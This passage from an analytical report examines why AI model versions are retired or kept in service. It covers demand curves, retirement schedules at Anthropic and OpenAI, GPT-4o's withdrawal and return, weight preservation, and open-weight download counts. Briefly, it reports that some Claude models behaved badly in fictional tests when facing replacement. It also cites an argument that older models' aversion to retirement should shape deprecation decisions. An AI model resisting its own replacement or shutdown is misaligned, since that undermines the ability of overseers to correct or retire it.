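Demand for a version falls before its retirement, but this is weak evidence that the fall causes the retirement. Nearly every version loses most of its share within a year, so developers could pick retirement dates at random after the first year and the fall in demand would still come first. A better test would check whether a developer retires versions with less traffic sooner than others of the same age. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test, though their data might allow one.

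The fall in share is at least not a result of the retirement notice, since a version has already lost 97.5% of its peak share when the notice arrives. The notice doesn't seem to speed up the remaining decline either. Versions typically lose share at 3.2 log points a year, which over the five months between the median notice and the median shutdown would take 2.5% of peak share down to about 0.7%. The actual figure is about 1%. (These medians come from different sets of versions, so the comparison is rough.)

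Operators set some retirement dates before a version has any customers, so those dates cannot depend on demand for that version. Microsoft now fixes the date at launch, 18 months ahead, with exceptions for some models. It previously gave a "not sooner than" date, typically one year ahead. Anthropic also gives each new model an earliest retirement date, a year after release.

| Version | Earliest date | Notice given | Retirement | Days after earliest date |
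|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2026 | None by 3 December | Still in service | At least 49 |

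Four of the five dates fall within about two months of the earliest one. Opus and Sonnet models differ in price and probably in customers, so the dates should be more scattered if Anthropic retired each version only once its traffic fell to some level.

Haiku 4.5 is the exception. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, came out only on 7 October 2026, eight days before Haiku 4.5's earliest retirement date. Anthropic may be waiting to give customers time to move. But a version without a successor also keeps more of its customers, so demand could explain this case equally well.

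OpenAI retires models in batches, not at a fixed age. *When the Model Retires* reports that it chose 23 October 2026 as the last day for six models, the oldest from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families and the newest o4-mini. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, confirms that old versions of GPT-4 and o1 went offline that day. GPT-4 was more than three years old and o4-mini about 18 months. Demand for all six is unlikely to have reached the same low point at once. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that this year's retirements were meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

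Age doesn't explain OpenAI's retirement dates well either. Two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 will stay in the API until 14 January 2027, five weeks longer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI may be keeping GPT-4o because customers built software around it, but the company doesn't publish either model's traffic.

Demand also affects retirement less directly, through cost. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. That makes sense if every version needs a copy or two and some engineers' time, however few people use it. Suppose an operator has ten old versions, each with two copies running at 10% of capacity. Together they do the work of two fully used copies. If all their customers move to one successor of the same size and speed, the operator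 can serve them with four copies running at 50% of capacity and free the chips that held the other 16. Retiring a single version with 100 busy copies would free almost no chips, because its customers would need about 100 copies of the successor.

Retiring a version saves chips mainly when demand for it is already low, unless its successor needs less compute to run. Developers may also have chosen 12 or 18 months because they knew few customers would be left by then. Demand probably influences how long versions last in general, while set schedules, successor releases and the practice of retiring several versions at once account for most of the differences between retirement dates.

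Governments can also stop a model from being served while demand is high. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within weeks of its first release. Anthropic now lists the model as active again, with an earliest retirement date in June 2027.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the app's main model until then, so low use does not explain its removal. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back.

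OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the same style as complacent and people-pleasing, and says some users had grown attached to it. VentureBeat relays an argument that this attachment was a sign of a problem with the model.

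On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised ample notice (Nairametrics, 2026). OpenAI explained the timing by saying that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had a menu of models. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure) and OpenAI counted all users, 0.1% of users would be 2% of subscribers. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o manually because it was no longer the default.

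That 0.1% could be about 100,000 people a day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That many people need very few copies. If each kept a conversation open for half an hour a day, about 2,100 conversations would be open on average and perhaps 5,000 at the busiest time. One copy could serve them all if it could handle 8,000 open conversations, as in the invented example near the start of this report.

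OpenAI therefore probably freed few chips by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it gave a different reason for doing so. It said that retiring models allowed it to focus on improving the ones most people use. Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and OpenAI kept the model in its API for the rest of the year. It announced the API shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its current policy promises six months' notice for generally available models. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the notice was shorter than required.

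GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months because a fairly small group of users was attached to it. The volume of use doesn't explain its return well, because OpenAI had already moved most users to GPT-5 and could have kept them there. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, the customers whose complaints could most directly cost it money. By February, such attachment was no longer enough to keep the model available, even though tens of thousands of people still chose it every day.

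Those users did not keep GPT-4o in service, but what they liked about it seems to have carried over to later models. OpenAI said that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including changes to personality and new controls for warmth. If we treat the new models as GPT-4o's descendants, this influence belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

### Claude Opus 3 and the preserved weights

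In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Storing weights costs little compared with serving them, because even a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard drive but needs several expensive chips to run.

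Anthropic gave reasons other than demand. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when faced with replacement, and Anthropic thought models might have interests of their own. It promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them.

A version with no served copies can be served again, unchanged, if its weights file has been preserved and someone decides to load it.

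The company went further with Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after retirement. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of the Claude app can still choose it and others can apply for API access. The survival analysis treats a version's life as ending at its announced shutdown, so it misses continued service like this.

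Anthropic chose to keep serving Opus 3 because it was interesting to study and because many people, including Anthropic employees, loved its character. It also arranged for the model to publish essays after the model expressed an interest in sharing its writing. Anthropic did not give usage figures. It made no similar promise for other models because the cost rises with each model it serves.

Users petitioned Anthropic to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 available permanently, even if only on a paid plan (*Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*). They also asked the company not to retire the model before 29 September 2026 and to give 60 days' warning. Anthropic met these last two requests and retired the model from the API on 30 November.

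People's attachment to a model can therefore keep it in service when it gets little traffic, but it seems to matter who those people are. Opus 3 had admirers on the staff of Anthropic, which decided whether to keep serving it. Neither model's usage is public, so Opus 3 may also have been cheaper to keep because fewer people wanted it.

Some critics think that neither usage volume nor users' affection should determine how long a version is served. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many older Claude models express strong aversion to their own retirement, and that ignoring this could make future models less safe. If developers accepted this argument, how long they served a version would depend partly on the model's stated preferences.

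### What outlasts a version

When a developer retires a version, it keeps its data, methods, partly trained models and engineers, and can use them to build the next one. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how long the resulting advantage lasts. For each of 22 developers, they took the capability of its best released version and subtracted the average for the five leading developers. They counted a jump in any month when a developer's own release raised this figure by at least 0.15 standard deviations, and found 47 jumps between March 2024 and October 2026.

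On average, the developer's lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the jump, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. The fitted rate of decline was 0.74 log points a year. Counting only jumps of at least 0.25 gave a rate of 0.47, and treating the size of the jump as a continuous measure gave 0.67. Zhang and colleagues summarise these rates as 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 3.2 for a version's share of revenue. At those rates, a developer's lead halves in 12 to 17 months, while a version's share halves in less than three.

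The estimates for developers are imprecise. The 90% interval around 0.74 runs from 0.17 to 1.42, and the interval around 0.47 includes zero. Even 1.42 is well below 2.4, the low end of the range for versions, so the difference in direction is more certain than any exact ratio.

The two rates also measure different things, a gap in capability and a share of revenue, but the capability coefficient of 2.74 can be used to convert roughly from the first to the second. A lead of 0.51 standard deviations multiplies a version's share by about 4.0 compared with an average leading rival at the same price, and a lead of 0.20 multiplies it by about 1.7. The developer's advantage in share therefore shrinks by about 0.85 log points in a year, which is faster than 0.5 to 0.7 but still only about a quarter of the rate for versions.

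Revenue shows a similar contrast. After a jump, the developer's extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year, though the interval is again wide. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, while the versions that earned it changed completely. It stayed ahead by releasing new models, which made up eight of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market in that period. The median Anthropic version arrived a week after a rival's.

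Retiring a version probably helps its developer keep customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend their own newer models as replacements, and a customer whose software is about to stop working may find it easiest to switch to the recommended model. This can't account for much of the persistence, because only about 1% of a version's peak share remains at shutdown. Most customers have moved by then, usually to a rival's version.

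Any lasting effect of demand on which models exist is more likely to come through developers than through particular files. A popular file gains copies for a few months, but its developer can spend the money it earns on chips and training that affect several later files. The developer can also apply what it learns from users to those files.

But a company with good researchers and rich backers could stay ahead with modest sales, so lasting leads don't show that customers caused them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, under most assumptions, what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2025 after paying for the computing power to serve their models was less than the value those models lost that year. Investors made up the difference, so their expectations also helped determine which developers could train a successor.

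## Open-weight models: downloads, hosts and private copies

A developer can retire a closed model because it controls who may serve the weights. It gives up that control when it publishes them. Any company with enough chips can then download the weights and sell access to the model, and a person with a good laptop can run a smaller model without anyone knowing. The developer can later delete its page for the model, but not the copies other people have saved.

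Licences restore little of that control. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 320,065 cases in which someone built one model on Hugging Face from another. The licence changed in 15% of them, usually from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. When a model built on Gemma has a different licence, that licence is most often Apache or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's conditions.

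### Many hosts, or only one

Demirer and colleagues had counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Most of the newcomers served open-weight models. But in the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 137 open-weight models had only one host, 32 had two, and 14 had ten or more. If a model's only host drops it, the model is no longer served publicly, as when a developer retires a closed model, but another company can start serving the open model the next day.

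The number of hosts is a rough minimum for the number of served copies, since each host normally needs at least one. It is a poor guide to the total, because a host may run one copy or a thousand.

Having many hosts also makes the number of copies less sensitive to traffic. Suppose a model's peak traffic would fill four copies. A single operator would run four, but 20 hosts sharing the traffic equally would run 20, because each would need a fifth of a copy but have to load a whole one. If traffic tripled, the single operator would need 12 copies, while the 20 hosts would still need only 20. Hosts that pool rarely used models on shared chips need fewer copies. Until the existing copies fill up, demand affects the number of copies mainly by leading companies to start or stop hosting the model.

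### What a download counts

Hugging Face's download counter, the most widely used measure of open models' popularity, tracks copies of the weights only indirectly. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, it counts requests for certain files, by default a small settings file called config.json. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without transferring it, so a program can add to the count without copying any weights. The daily figures that publishers can export include repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers unique counts only as an add-on to an expensive plan.

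A company that saves a model once and loads it onto 1,000 chips adds one download, while a program that restarts 1,000 times a day and fetches the model each time adds 1,000 downloads daily, even if it never runs more than one copy at a time.

The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is several years old and turns text into lists of numbers for use in search. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives it about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or roughly 85 a second. This rate doesn't determine how many copies are running, because that also depends on how long each one runs. Assuming each download put one copy in memory, about 5,000 would be running at any time if each ran for a minute, and more than seven million if each ran for a day.

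One model had 9.1% of all downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, and the top ten together had about a quarter, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Friedman warns that spending on computing is not necessarily concentrated in the same way.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records to produce cleaner download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The uncleaned count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone reached 70% of that download total in seven months, which suggests that repeated downloads greatly inflate the public figures.

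Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to old software that keeps loading them automatically. For example, the serving program vLLM downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. That filter removes most of the test traffic, but it also removes old models that people still rely on, so the filtered data cannot be used to measure how long models stay in use.

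Published totals also conflict. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of the 2.96 million models on the site in August 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues had found twice as many a year earlier. A model's actual lifetime downloads cannot fall, so either the two counts use different rules or many models have disappeared from the site. Users in a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, saw the all-time counts displayed by Hugging Face fall from one day to the next, but could not establish why.

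### Compressed files and model families

Developers can rank in opposite orders by downloads and by marketplace traffic. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Alibaba's Qwen models processed 5.6 trillion, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. But in February 2026, people downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice the combined figure for eight other leading developers, including DeepSeek, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. Qwen includes many small models that run on ordinary computers, whereas DeepSeek's best-known models need a rack of expensive chips, so most people use them through a host.

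Many people download a repackaged copy of a model instead of the developer's original file, so counting only the original files misses much of the demand for a model. The account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for home computers, had 16.4% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts together had 14.2%.

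Repackagers usually compress a model, while other users fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Laufer and colleagues mapped both kinds of descendant among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Because compressed versions rarely lead to further models, it makes sense to count them as copies of the original and fine-tunes as new versions.

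Laufer and colleagues also tested how closely fine-tunes resemble their relatives by comparing the models' descriptive labels (such as licence, language and task), not their weights. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same model were, on average, more like each other than like their parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite result, so people must have been changing models in similar ways. These changes belong in the transmission term of the Price equation.

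Recent growth in the number of models derived from Qwen looks linear. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 of these models, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the total grew by more than a third in seven months. If Qwen had attracted new derivatives in proportion to the number it already had, growth would have been exponential and the daily number would also have risen by more than a third, but the top of that range is only 17% above the bottom.

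### Llama after its peak

Meta's Llama was the leading open model family in 2024, but Meta has released few models since. Lambert and Brand's figures give very different impressions of what happened to Llama.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads | 324 million (September 2025) | 476 million (March 2026) |
| Share of new models built on the tracked open models | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
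| Share of tokens among OpenRouter's ten most-used open models | 37% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) |

The first row is a running total, so it rises as long as anyone downloads Llama. The monthly rate is more informative, and it was still high at about 25 million. The public count combines downloads from automated tests, from people who wanted to run Llama and from companies restarting software they built years ago.

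The zero in the last row may also be misleading, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data for only the top ten open models each month, and Llama could have ranked eleventh. But the two lower rows measure new choices of model more directly than downloads do, and both fell sharply. Llama had probably lost most of its appeal for new projects while remaining in much existing software.

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 may be a different case. It is also old, but search systems can go on using it for years because a small, cheap model does the job well enough. Heavy downloading of an old model is therefore not always a sign of neglect by its users. Still, no model from 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded, according to theCUBE Research, so a ranking by downloads responds very slowly to improvements in the best models.

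### Why cheaper models have a minority of the tokens

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models on OpenRouter cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score in December 2025. Based on the price coefficient of 0.69 from Zhang and colleagues, an open model priced 90% lower should get almost five times the share of an otherwise identical closed model. OpenRouter had also listed twice as many open models as closed ones. Yet open models had only 25% of its tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Aubakirova and colleagues put their share there at about a third in late 2025.

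Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, or buyers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer customer support. The disadvantage need not be very large. With a capability coefficient of 2.74, a 90% lower price would be fully offset if buyers regarded an open model as 0.6 standard deviations worse than its benchmark score.

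A third reason is probably that the customers who care most about holding the weights can run the model on their own machines, and their tokens never pass through a marketplace.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall after August 2025 to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. As with earlier releases, open models could have lost share to them without losing traffic.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable overall share for 2026, but prices have changed. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. This comparison does not hold capability constant, so it does not directly update the earlier one. A 15% discount would raise a model's share by only about 12%, so the leading open models now have to compete mostly on quality.

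### Which copies should count

A stored file that nobody loads should not count as a served copy, and neither should a download. A stored file makes it possible to return a model to service, but one safe copy is nearly as good as a million for that purpose.

The fairest way to count copies in use is by the time they spend loaded and ready to answer. A copy of Llama that a bank runs all year counts as one full copy for that year, however many times the bank downloaded it. A copy of OPT-125M that vLLM loads for a two-minute test counts for two minutes. A compressed copy counts as much as an uncompressed one, though it uses less hardware.

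Private copies on home computers are the hardest case. Suppose a million people each run the same model on their own laptops for ten minutes a day. They store a million files, but on average only about 7,000 copies are in memory at once. If the same people used a hosted version, all their conversations might fit on one copy, given the capacity of 8,000 open conversations assumed at the start of this report. Counting by loaded time therefore gives the laptops about 7,000 times as many copies for the same use. That count is correct, but it would be a poor guide to how much people use the model.

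### Demand for open and closed models

Demand affects the number of running copies more strongly in private use than for closed models, because each new user at home loads another copy, while a new user of a hosted model usually joins a batch on an existing one. But falling demand has less effect on the number of stored copies, because an unused file can stay on a disk for years and the developer can't delete it.

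The effect may also be stronger for hosted copies, because a host can respond to demand for an open model without the developer's permission and can keep serving an old version when the developer wants to promote its successor. Traffic moves quickly between open models. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, two DeepSeek models had more than half of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter. But closed models also lose share very quickly, and the main regression by Zhang and colleagues gives one capability coefficient for open and closed models together, so it cannot show which kind responds more strongly.

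Researchers could test how demand affects hosting with data from OpenRouter, which has published traffic for each model's ten largest hosts since April 2025. The data would show whether companies stop offering a model soon after they lose traffic for it. For open models with ten or more hosts, researchers could compare companies that lost traffic with others that kept it while serving the same weights. This is rarely possible for closed models, because one or two companies decide whether to serve each version.
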